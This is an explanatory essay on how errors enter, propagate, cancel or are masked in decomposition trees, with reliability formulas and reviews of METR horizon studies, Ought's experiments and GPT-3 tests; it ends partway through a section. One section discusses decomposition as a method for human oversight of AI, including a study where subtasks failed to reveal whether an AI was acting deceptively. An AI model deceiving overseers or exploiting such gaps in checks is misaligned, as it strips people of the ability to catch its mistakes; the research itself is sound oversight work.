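# How errors spread and compound in trees of subquestions

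## Decomposition trees and the ways an error reaches the root

A decomposition tree is a way to answer a hard question by answering easier ones. A person or program splits the question into subquestions, splits those again if they are still too hard, answers the smallest ones directly, and then combines the answers level by level into an answer to the original question. A committee of inquiry works roughly like this when it assigns chapters to its members and then agrees on a joint conclusion. So do many systems built on large language models, in which one model writes subquestions and passes them to others. Mistakes can enter at any point, and whether a mistake reaches the final answer depends on the shape of the tree and the wording of the original question, as well as on how good the individual answers are.

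### Counting 27 trial reports

Suppose a reviewer has 27 reports of clinical trials and wants to know how many of the trials had a placebo group (patients who received a dummy treatment). She could read all the reports and keep a tally, but she splits the question into three instead: how many among reports 1 to 9, 10 to 18, and 19 to 27? She splits each of these into three questions about three reports each, and each of those into three questions about single reports. One person, or one call to a language model, can answer a question like "Did the trial in report 14 have a placebo group?" from one document. She then combines the answers level by level: three yes-or-no answers give a count out of three, three of those counts give a count out of nine, and three of those give the total.

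Every question in the tree is a node. The original question is the root, and the 27 questions about single reports, which someone answers directly, are the leaves. A split turns one question into subquestions, and a merge turns the subanswers into an answer to the question above them. Depth is the number of levels of splitting below the root and breadth is the number of subquestions per split, so this tree has a depth of three and a breadth of three. An operation is one split, one merge or one leaf answer, and each operation counts as one chance of error.

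| Each question covers | Questions | Splits | Merges | Leaf answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 reports (the root) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 reports | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 reports | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 report (the leaves) | 27 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Total | 40 | 13 | 13 | 27 |

That makes 53 operations, any of which can go wrong. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents a method that cuts a long task into the smallest possible steps, and raises the objection that a task divided into *s* separate calls to a language model has *s* possible points of failure instead of one. It replies that small steps also let a system detect and correct errors one at a time, which a single large call does not allow. Both points apply to the reviewer, who has more chances to make a mistake but can go back to report 14 without rereading the other 26.

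### Local errors, propagated errors and recoveries

A local error is a mistake made by an operation whose inputs were correct. In the counting tree, a leaf goes wrong if report 14 mentions a placebo only when describing someone else's earlier trial and the reader thinks it was used in this one. A merge goes wrong if the reviewer adds 3, 4 and 4 and gets 12. A split goes wrong if she leaves report 18 out of every group or puts it in two of them. If she puts it in two, the total can be wrong even when all 27 reports are read correctly.

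A numbered stack of reports is easy to split, so bad splits are probably more common elsewhere than in this example. *FineVerify* (2026), which describes a way to check web search results against each requirement in a question, includes a small audit of splits made by the model Gemini-3-flash. One in 30 was faulty. The question required an author who had received two nominations for a writing award, and the model turned this single requirement into two statements about a nomination. The same nomination could satisfy both statements, so together they did not require two nominations.

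A propagated error is a wrong answer caused by a wrong input. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) traces one through a search system in which a larger model plans the subquestions and a small one looks up the answers. The system had to find the mother of Hugh Montgomerie's father. A weak planning model had the small model look up Hugh's mother instead, and the small model correctly returned Anne Livingstone. The next subquestion was who Anne Livingstone's parents were. Each lookup was accurate, but the system's final answer was Helenor Hay instead of Margaret Montgomerie. With a stronger planner, the same small model correctly identified Hugh's father and then his father's mother.

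The paper's conclusion that no quality of execution can rescue a fundamentally flawed plan seems too strong as a general claim. Anyone who merged the answers with the original question still in view could see that the chain runs through a mother and not a father. But the small model didn't have the original question in view, so it had no basis for rejecting the plan. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe this kind of compliance with a term from the study of organizations, the "zone of indifference", which means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They warn that in long chains of delegation, a wide zone lets small misunderstandings of intent spread quickly because each agent passes them along.

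Recovery, the opposite of propagation, is a correct answer produced despite a wrong input. *H²R* (2026) measured both by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve mathematical problems in three linked parts, using its own answers to the first two as hints for the third. The model got the third part right 57.1% of the time when both earlier answers were right, and 23.8% of the time when both were wrong. Even with two correct hints, it failed the last part in about 43% of cases.

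Earlier mistakes surely explain some of the 33-point gap, which the paper presents as direct evidence that they undermine later answers. But problem difficulty could explain some of it too. The comparison sorts problems by how the model happened to do on them, and a problem hard enough that the model fails it twice is probably harder the third time too, whatever hints the model is given. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to plant wrong answers in problems that the model had otherwise got right.

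### Four fates of one wrong leaf

In the trial reports example, suppose the true total is 11, with 3 in the first nine reports, 4 in the middle nine and 4 in the last nine. Report 13 belongs in the count, but 14 and 15 do not. The reader of report 14 makes the mistake about the earlier trial and answers yes.

If nothing else happens, the mistake changes the root. Reports 13 to 15 yield a count of 2 instead of 1, the middle nine yield 5 instead of 4, and the total comes out at 12. All three merges on the way up were correct additions, so the tree contains one local error and three propagated ones. The total doesn't look odd. Engineers who study hardware faults call this silent data corruption, meaning that the output is wrong but looks normal. *FastFlip* (2024) describes how they look for it. They take a correct run of a program, introduce one error at one point, such as a flipped bit, let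 the program run on, and record what happens to the output. They repeat this for other points. The error may leave the output unaffected, corrupt it silently, or cause a noticeable problem, such as a crash, a run that takes far too long, or visibly malformed output.

A second mistake can cancel the first. Suppose the reader of report 22 overlooks a placebo group. The last nine reports now give 3 instead of 4, and the root merge adds 3, 5 and 3 to get 11. The total is right, but two leaves and four intermediate counts are wrong. If the second mistake had been about report 13 instead, the two would have cancelled at the first merge, and every count above the leaves would have been correct. In either case the total is right only by luck. Opposite mistakes don't cancel in a list, so a reviewer who next asks *which* trials had a placebo group will get a list that wrongly includes one trial and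 omits another.

The person merging the answers may instead notice the error, but only if she has something to compare them with, since "yes, yes, no" looks plausible by itself. If each leaf answer comes with the sentence it rests on, she may see that the sentence from report 14 is about a different trial. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a similar check in a tree that computes the distance between two points in a network. The procedure asks for the first point on the path from *x* to *y*, then checks directly whether that point is a neighbor of *x*. If it is not, the procedure returns a question mark instead of a number. This stops the wrong answer but leaves the root without an answer until someone asks again.

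The fourth possibility is that the root question makes the mistake irrelevant. Suppose the reviewer only wants to know whether *any* of the 27 trials had a placebo group. Eleven did, so a false yes for report 14 doesn't change the answer. The mistake stops mattering at the first merge, because report 13 is in the same group of three and already makes that group's answer a yes. In computing this is called masking, and *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of computing that tolerates faults, defines it exactly. The definition splits a computation into a first part *g* and a remaining part *h*. If *g* produces a faulty value *m* on input *i*, the fault is masked when *h*(*m*) is still an output that the specification of the whole computation permits for *i*.

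Under this definition, whether a wrong leaf matters depends on the specification, which for a tree means the root question. The same wrong leaf makes the answer to "how many?" wrong but leaves the answer to "any?" correct. For "any?", it also matters whether the error is a false yes or a false no. If none of the 27 trials had used a placebo, a single false yes would have made the answer wrong, whereas a false no does so only when it misses the one trial that qualifies.

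Where an error disappears can also matter. In software testing, "failed error propagation" occurs when a faulty statement corrupts a program's internal state but the corruption disappears before anyone could observe it. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) distinguishes errors that vanish inside the unit of code where they arose from those that leave the unit but vanish before the system produces its output. In a tree, an error that vanishes at the first merge doesn't affect any later count, but one that vanishes only at the root merge has already made every count on its path wrong, and anyone who reuses those counts inherits the error.

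The simplest formula for a tree's reliability multiplies together the chances that each operation is right. Because errors can cancel or be masked, the formula holds only under a condition. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states it for a sequence of stages, requiring that the result is correct only when every stage is correct, with "no error masking". A tree that meets this condition is an all-must-hold tree. The counting tree comes close, since only a lucky cancellation breaks the rule, but the "any?" tree is far from meeting it.

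### Why AI oversight depends on the root

Much of the interest in these trees comes from the AI safety problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot judge as a whole. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that to get the most benefit from AI systems that surpass people, people will have to amplify their ability to check those systems' output. One way might be to cut the work into pieces small enough for a person, or a model people already trust, to do or check.

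*Factored Cognition*, a project description by the non-profit research organization Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and so do 100 very fast copies of you. Each copy has 100 assistants of its own, and so on down. Which questions could you still not answer? "Factored cognition" refers to arrangements like this, in which many small and mostly independent tasks add up to sophisticated reasoning. In a May 2018 talk, Ought described a working version. Each question gets its own workspace, where one person can take notes, reply or ask subquestions, within a budget that she divides among the subquestions. Different people answer the subquestions, and everyone sees only their own workspace.

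Decomposition is attractive for safety because a bad result would have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. But isolation also makes errors harder to catch, as the third fate shows, because a person who sees only the answers to her subquestions has little to check them against. Ought's talk also raised the worry that an algorithm automating the steps by imitating people might act when it should abstain. Even a fairly low rate of such mistakes could cascade into a series of inappropriate actions.

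Christiano and colleagues turned the same structure into a training method called iterated amplification. A person answers a question by putting subquestions to several copies of a model and deciding how to use the replies. The model then learns to imitate the answers of this team, the person gets the improved copies, and the cycle repeats. The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies does better than a single copy alone, though ten percent better would be enough. In their experiments the method learned five toy algorithmic tasks, but a hand-written program, not a person, split up the questions. As they note, the results therefore don't show whether people can split up interesting real questions. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at one level of the tree than the model was on questions one level down, because each correct answer requires several correct answers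 from the level below.

Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the methods that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) have since tested a simpler relative of it in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They had the model GPT-5-mini break questions into subtasks, pass the subtasks it was unsure of to people and assemble the final answer. They used 191 questions on which the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 10 to 25 percentage points on three sets of questions that fall into independent parts, including questions about long texts. It did not rise on three sets that asked people to detect deception. They guess that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. If so, the failure came from how the model split the questions.

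In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried a similar scheme on 3,957 items, with Gemini writing the subtasks and filling in the answers it was confident of. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of the items unaided and 64.5% with the subtasks. But on the items that Gemini got wrong when working alone, the panels' accuracy was 36.2% unaided and 21.8% with the subtasks. For oversight, that drop matters more than the small gain in average accuracy, because overseers are there to correct the model's mistakes. On one of the eight datasets, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison was observational and did not identify a causal effect.

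Anyone who builds a decomposition tree, or has to decide whether to believe one, needs to settle how often the root may be wrong, work out how reliable each operation must be to stay within that limit, choose a split, and find out where errors enter. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues group the ways to make a system dependable into four kinds: fault prevention, fault tolerance, fault removal and fault forecasting. For a tree, these correspond roughly to splitting the question well, asking the same subquestion more than once, checking answers and repairing the bad ones, and reporting how much confidence the root answer deserves.

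## Working out how reliable each step must be

The reviewer with 27 trial reports can plan backwards from the total. She decides how often she could accept a wrong total, counts the operations that could make it wrong, and works out how reliable each one must be. The calculation is short because her counting tree is close to an all-must-hold tree.

### Counting operations and multiplying

Take a full tree with breadth *b* and depth *d*. It has one question at the top, *b* on the next level, *b*² on the level after that, and *b*ᵈ leaves at the bottom. Every question above the leaves needs one split and one merge. There are 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ⁻¹ such questions, which comes to (*b*ᵈ − 1)/(*b* − 1), so the number of operations is

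*N* = 2(*b*ᵈ − 1)/(*b* − 1) + *b*ᵈ.

With a breadth of three this simplifies to 2 × 3ᵈ − 1, which gives the 53 operations of the counting tree.

Let *p* be the chance that an operation is right when its inputs are right, and suppose *p* is the same everywhere. The first operation succeeds with probability *p*, the first two with probability *p* × *p*, and the whole tree with probability *p*ᴺ. A reviewer who makes one mistake per hundred operations gets the whole tree right with probability 0.99⁵³, or about 59%. To find the *p* she needs for a target reliability, she takes the *N*th root of the target. For the answer at the root of the tree to be right 95% of the time, *p* must be 0.99903, an error rate of about 0.1%.

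| Depth (breadth 3) | Operations | Root right at 1% error each | Error each for a 95% root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 17 | 84% | 0.30% |
| 3 | 53 | 59% | 0.097% |
| 4 | 161 | 20% | 0.032% |
| 5 | 485 | 0.8% | 0.011% |

Each extra level roughly triples the number of operations, so the error rate per operation has to fall to about a third to keep the root answer equally reliable. At depth five, an error rate of 1% makes the root answer almost certainly wrong. For the root answer to be right 95% of the time, the error rate can be no higher than about one mistake in 9,500 operations.

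A shortcut that avoids taking a 53rd root is to divide the error tolerated at the root of the tree by the number of operations. With a 5% tolerance and 53 operations, each operation can have an error rate of up to 0.094%. The chance that at least one operation fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, however the errors are related, so this limit is safe even where multiplying success probabilities is not.

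The error budget doesn't have to be shared equally either. A spreadsheet can divide a numbered stack and add three counts without error. If software does the 13 splits and 13 merges, the whole 5% can go to the 27 readings, and each may fail 0.19% of the time, nearly double the earlier allowance. Even if the readings don't improve, the root's reliability rises from 59% to 76%. Reading each report several times and taking a vote can lower the error rate further.

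### The longest chain an error rate allows

Solving *p*ⁿ = *s* for *n* gives the longest chain of operations that still succeeds with probability *s*: *n* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), rounded down.

| Error per operation | Longest chain at 50% success | Longest chain at 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0 |
| 1% | 68 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 692 | 51 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 512 |

Once errors are rare, ln(*p*) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the 50% chain. Going from 90% to 91% accuracy adds less than one step, while going from 98% to 99% lengthens the chain from 34 steps to 68. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that benchmarks of short tasks understate progress, because a gain that looks small on single questions can multiply the length of task a model can finish. The paper derives the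 rate at which the 50% chain grows with *p* as ln 2/(*p*(ln *p*)²), which is about a hundred times larger at 99% accuracy than at 90%.

They present the formula as an illustration and test its assumptions separately. In their experiments, accuracy per step fell as a run went on, so using the step accuracy from the start of a run would overestimate the achievable chain length.

### When one branch or one leaf is enough

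Some questions tolerate errors far better. A mathematician may have three approaches to a theorem and need only one to work. If each approach is a tree that succeeds 59% of the time, all three fail with probability 0.41³, so she gets a proof about 93% of the time. If one sound branch is enough at every level of the tree, adding depth barely reduces reliability. With 1% error per operation, the root is right about 98% of the time at both depth three and depth five, because the only operations with no substitute are the split and merge at the top.

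This depends on the approaches failing independently and on whoever merges them being able to tell a sound branch from an unsound one. A mathematician can check a proof, but in the "any?" tree for the trial reports, a false yes is mistaken for a success.

In other trees, the answer depends on a single leaf. If the reviewer wants the number of patients in report 14, only the operations on the path to that leaf matter: three splits, one reading and three merges. If each operation has a 1% chance of error, all seven are correct 93% of the time, and all eleven on a path of depth five are correct 90% of the time. But this assumes that the other leaves return no false hits. If she is looking for the one trial that used a certain drug and doesn't know which report describes it, a false hit in any of the other 26 can displace the right answer, which makes the tree almost as sensitive to errors as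 an all-must-hold tree.

### A theorem with too few merges

*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal guarantee for such trees. Its system handles texts too long for a language model to read at once. Ordinary code, modelled on the lambda calculus (a minimal formal language of functions), splits the text and normally combines the results, while the model reads only the leaves. The theorem guarantees that the whole system's accuracy is at least the leaf accuracy to the power *b*ᵈ, times the merge accuracy to the power *d*.

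The exponent on leaf accuracy is right for an all-must-hold tree, which has *b*ᵈ leaves. The exponent on merge accuracy is too low because it counts one merge per level, while a full tree has (*b*ᵈ − 1)/(*b* − 1) merges, the number Roy and colleagues use when they add up the work of merging. With a breadth and depth of three, the tree has 13 merges, but the exponent counts only 3. If leaves and merges are each 99% accurate and fail independently, the theorem gives a lower bound of 74%, but the tree's actual accuracy is 67%. The gap widens with depth. At depth five, with perfect leaves and 99% accurate merges, the bound is 95% and the actual accuracy is 30%.

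The theorem would hold if "merge accuracy" meant the chance that all the merges on a level succeed together. But the paper defines it for a single merge, and the chance that all of them succeed would be lower on levels with more merges. The mistake doesn't affect the result when flawless code does the merging, or when there is only one level of splitting, as in the paper's worked example. It matters when a model does the merging in a deeper tree.

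Roy and colleagues make a similar mistake when they conclude that the tree's accuracy falls only as a power of the text's length, while the accuracy of a direct call to the model falls exponentially. They use leaf accuracy to the power *d*, but their own theorem has *b*ᵈ in the exponent, which makes the tree's accuracy fall exponentially with length too.

The theorem's assumptions even favor the direct call in this worst case. Under them, a call's accuracy is a peak value times a factor that decays exponentially with the length of the text. When the text is split into equal leaves and their accuracies are multiplied, the decay factors combine into exactly the factor for the whole text, but the peak value counts once per leaf instead of just once. So the case for splitting has to rest on texts that don't fit into one call, or on questions where a wrong leaf often does no damage. For questions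 that a single leaf answers, the theorem gives the same accuracy at any length, which holds if the code can locate that leaf or discard false hits.

### LeCun's argument about long outputs

The best-known use of the multiplication rule is about single answers, not trees. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied it to the tokens (words or fragments of words) that a language model produces one by one. A Japanese web note, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces his wording. If each token has probability *e* of leaving the "tree" of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At *e* = 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens practically never. LeCun thinks training can reduce *e* but not remove the problem, so models will have to stop producing text token by token. He was still calling such models "doomed"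 at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Nobody disputes the algebra, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies two disputed assumptions, that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption.

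One reply is that most tokens don't affect whether the answer is right. For example, an odd choice of adjective doesn't make a count of trials wrong. This slows the decline but doesn't change its shape, because the formula still applies to the tokens that matter, even if they are only one in fifty.

*Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the point that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice, and correct it, so errors need not pile up. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of making a right interim result wrong and a 10% chance of correcting a wrong one. As the run gets longer, the share of right results settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. Without correction, it would be 59% after 53 steps and under 1% after 485.

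Some evidence suggests that this describes real models better. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table pairing words with numbers and asked for the sum of a list of words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at lists of four words when it had to answer immediately. Its counterpart R1, which reasons in writing first, managed lists of more than 100. R1 produces many more tokens per answer, so it should have done worse if each token carried the same risk of ruining the result. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repairing errors, though, because writing out the working also makes each addition easier.

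LeCun's argument holds only for errors that are both fatal and impossible to repair. If such errors occur, they compound and limit the length of the output. A builder can put the rate of these errors into the formula, but using the rate of all errors would make the tree look less reliable than it is.

### Ord's half-life and METR's horizons

The most public test of the same rule has been on AI agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks. METR, a research organization, gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths of task, measured by how long they take a skilled person, at which the agent succeeds 50% and 80% of the time.

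Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. In survival analysis, the chance of failing in the next moment after getting this far is called the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, so the 50% horizon is a half-life and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This is the all-must-hold tree with minutes in place of operations. Ord took a good fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task.

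Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference from 0.322 to be within the margin of error.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant hazard much worse. On METR's original task suite, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant hazard would predict an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

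Some of that gap comes from the curve fitting. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted METR's public data with other rules for selecting and weighting tasks. On the original suite, Zhao's curve for Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 132 minutes, and its slope implies an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to METR's, but the 50% horizon is less than half of METR's. I would not rely much on the ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon when it is this sensitive to the fitting, except that the direction is consistent. Zhao's slopes for frontier models across METR's two suites imply ratios between 0.10 and 0.29, below Ord's 0.322.

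### Falling hazard, or a mixture of tasks

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for how the hazard changes over time. A value of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower value means it falls. The models clustered around 0.6, and people were at 0.37. A value of 0.6 would make the 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. On this reading, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

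A footnote in Ord's first paper had already suggested a rival explanation, that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have a half-life of 10 hours, with a constant hazard within every task. The overall success rate falls below 80% at about 20 minutes, mainly because of the hard tasks, but the easy ones keep it above 50% until about 97 minutes. The ratio of these two times is 0.21, even though the hazard doesn't fall within any task.

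Zhao proves that this ambiguity arises whenever a curve of the type METR fits has an 80% horizon at most a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Such a curve can be produced exactly by a mixture of constant hazards, or by tasks whose hazard rises as they go on. METR's ratio for Opus 4.5 is 0.09, well below a quarter. This rules out a single constant hazard shared by all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant hazard.

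Tasks seem to differ a lot. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, all successes or all failures, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. The average share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. These scores give partial credit, so they don't measure a hazard directly, but one failure rate per minute is unlikely to describe both kinds of work.

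Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard within a task is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long, so the length at which two runs both succeed half the time should be half the ordinary 50% horizon. A falling hazard would make it shorter than half, and a rising one longer. Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling hazard. For all five frontier models on the original suite, the data pointed to a rising one.

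On METR's newer suite, results for nine of ten frontier models also suggested that hazards rise, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually been timed on. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued, which METR's data cannot confirm. If long tasks are instead disproportionately hard for agents, the same pattern would appear. The newer evidence therefore weakens the claim that hazards fall but doesn't establish that they rise.

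A mix of easy and hard questions also affects the accuracy of trees. Suppose half the questions put to the depth-five tree are easy, with 0.2% error per operation, and half are hard, with 1.8%. The average error rate is 1%, for which the formula gives a root accuracy of 0.8%. The tree would actually be right about 19% of the time, and nearly all of its correct answers would be to easy questions. Someone who sets a budget from average error rates will therefore underestimate the tree's overall accuracy and overestimate its accuracy on hard questions.

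A builder also can't read a leaf's reliability off a published horizon. Ord points out that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's type of curve gives, and that the data don't favor either. The error rate has to come from tests on questions of the size the leaves will have. By the inverse formula, to be 95% confident that a leaf fails no more than 0.1% of the time, the builder needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), or about 3,000 correct answers with no mistakes. A depth-five tree calls for a failure rate of no more than 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 correct answers to confirm.

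## How root accuracy changed with depth and breadth in experiments

If the chances of success simply multiplied, every extra level of splitting would make the root answer less reliable. Experimenters have tested this by varying depth in two ways, which are easy to confuse. Some allow more levels of splitting on the same questions, which shows whether further splitting helps. Others use questions with more layers of nesting, which need deeper trees. Accuracy nearly always falls as nesting increases, but those questions are also harder, and a model that tries to answer them without splitting them may do even worse.

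### Film reviews judged one step at a time

In January 2020, Ought reported an experiment that varied the depth but kept the questions the same. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not seen the review each saw one step and rated how likely it was to hold.

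At depth 0, judges saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, some judges rated whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others rated whether the subclaims, if true, supported the root claim. A depth-2 tree had 4.2 steps on average, one at the root and about three below it. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones.

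Ought turned the ratings into verdicts using two settings, a percentile and a threshold. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, for example, a step passes if roughly three quarters of its judges rate it above 50%. A tree passes only if all its steps pass. The table shows the results with the settings that worked best at each depth, which Ought chose after seeing the data.

| Depth | Steps per tree | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
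|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The first row shows how much the choice of settings can inflate measured accuracy. Judges who saw only the claim could not tell whether it was true. Their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. The best settings still produced an accuracy of 0.55.

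Accuracy rose only slightly, from 33 correct verdicts out of 51 at depth 1 to 34 out of 49 at depth 2, and Ought does not claim a difference. The design also favored depth 2, because the experts had instructions to write claims that suited depth-2 trees, and the judges of the root step could read up to 600 characters at depth 2 but only 400 at depth 1. The experiment is some evidence that people can judge an argument from fragments, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a second level helps.

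Judges also disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. The average rating was usually above 50%, even for false claims. This explains why the best depth-2 setting used the 1st percentile, which in effect let the most skeptical judge decide. A step passed if even that judge rated it above 23%. Raising the threshold to 29% lowered accuracy to 0.67. The 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% gave 0.59, and the median with a threshold of 75% gave 0.55, the same as for judges who had seen no evidence.

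### Nine false claims accepted, twelve true claims rejected

Ought examined the mistakes made with the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. Nine false claims passed, usually for two reasons at once. In eight of them, judges overlooked that part of a claim had no evidence behind it, and in eight, a step was too complex to judge reliably.

One of the false claims was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats," by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Other passages made their age clear (one was a college graduate), but the second expert could hardly fit that evidence into a 200-character quotation. More generally, according to Ought, a quotation alone can make a false claim seem more than 60% likely when someone with the whole review would put it below 10%.

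Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but not whether the politics were the reason for the excitement. The reviewer actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The error was in the merge, because the root claim didn't follow from the subclaims. The second expert could answer only with quotations, and so couldn't point out the missing link.

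Twelve true claims failed. In six cases, the evidence was indirect, as when a reviewer's long description implies that a film is good without saying so. In five, it was debatable whether the claim was true. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve failures, so better judges alone would not have prevented those eight.

Ought suggests using larger trees to address several of these problems, since each step could then be simpler. But one rejected step rejects the whole tree, so adding steps also adds chances to reject a true claim. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, a true claim with 4.2 steps fails about 36% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴·²). A third level with three subclaims per claim would bring the tree to 13 steps, and about 75% of true claims would fail.

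The same rule also makes false claims less likely to pass. If judges accept an unsound step 40% of the time, a false claim with only that step passes 40% of the time. If the claim also has 3.2 sound steps, each with a 10% chance of rejection, it passes only 29% of the time. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so the rule suited its purpose. But to lose no more than 10% of true claims in a 4.2-step tree, judges would have to reject sound steps only 2.5% of the time. A threshold that works for single steps is too strict for larger trees, and Ought avoided this problem only by choosing new settings at each depth.

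Ought hoped to show that accuracy improves with depth, and to move on to much longer texts. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, commented under Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later update.

### Nested arithmetic with GPT-3

EleutherAI, a research collective, ran an early test of decomposition with GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. The test used two kinds of problem. In the first, GPT-3 worked out an arithmetic expression with nested brackets from the inside outward, with no branching. In the second, each function called the function below it twice, so every extra level doubled the number of leaves. GPT-3 split these function problems into subquestions and merged the answers.

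| Depth | Brackets, in steps | Brackets, directly | Functions, split up | Functions, directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell with depth in every column, but at every depth splitting a problem was more accurate than answering it directly. The problems got harder with depth, so the drop in accuracy on split problems doesn't show that splitting hurts.

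Accuracy fell more steeply with depth on the problems that branched. At depth 2, accuracy was 59% of its depth-1 level on the bracket problems but only 26% on the function problems. This fits the multiplication rule, since a branching tree gains operations faster than a chain as it deepens. However, the function problems were much harder even at depth 1, so breadth is not the only difference between the two sets.

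The function results give another check on that rule. If both halves of a tree must be right and they fail independently, accuracy at one depth can be no higher than the square of the accuracy one level shallower. That would allow at most 4.8% at depth 2 and 0.3% at depth 3, but GPT-3 got 5.7% and 0.9%. These percentages are too small to support a firm conclusion, though the excess may arise because the halves don't fail independently. In one of EleutherAI's examples, a function calls the one below it twice with the same number, so the two halves would tend to be right or wrong together.

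Formatting errors also lowered accuracy. The share of malformed outputs on the bracket problems, mostly with unbalanced brackets, rose from 4.5% at depth 1 to 46.3% at depth 3. The share of wrong steps, which excludes malformed outputs, also rose, from 34% to 80%, so GPT-3 was getting worse at the arithmetic as well as the notation. EleutherAI concluded that the individual steps had become too complex for it. On multiple-choice word problems, where each step took more thought, GPT-3 reached only 22.5% accuracy when working in two steps, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

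### Depth and length in logical expressions

In most of these experiments, deeper trees also have more operations, so the effects of depth and number of operations are hard to separate. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) separates them. It trains small GPT-2-type models to evaluate expressions made of true, false, AND, OR and NOT. An expression's length is its number of operators, and its depth is its number of levels of nesting. An expression with nine operators can therefore be shallow and wide or deep and narrow.

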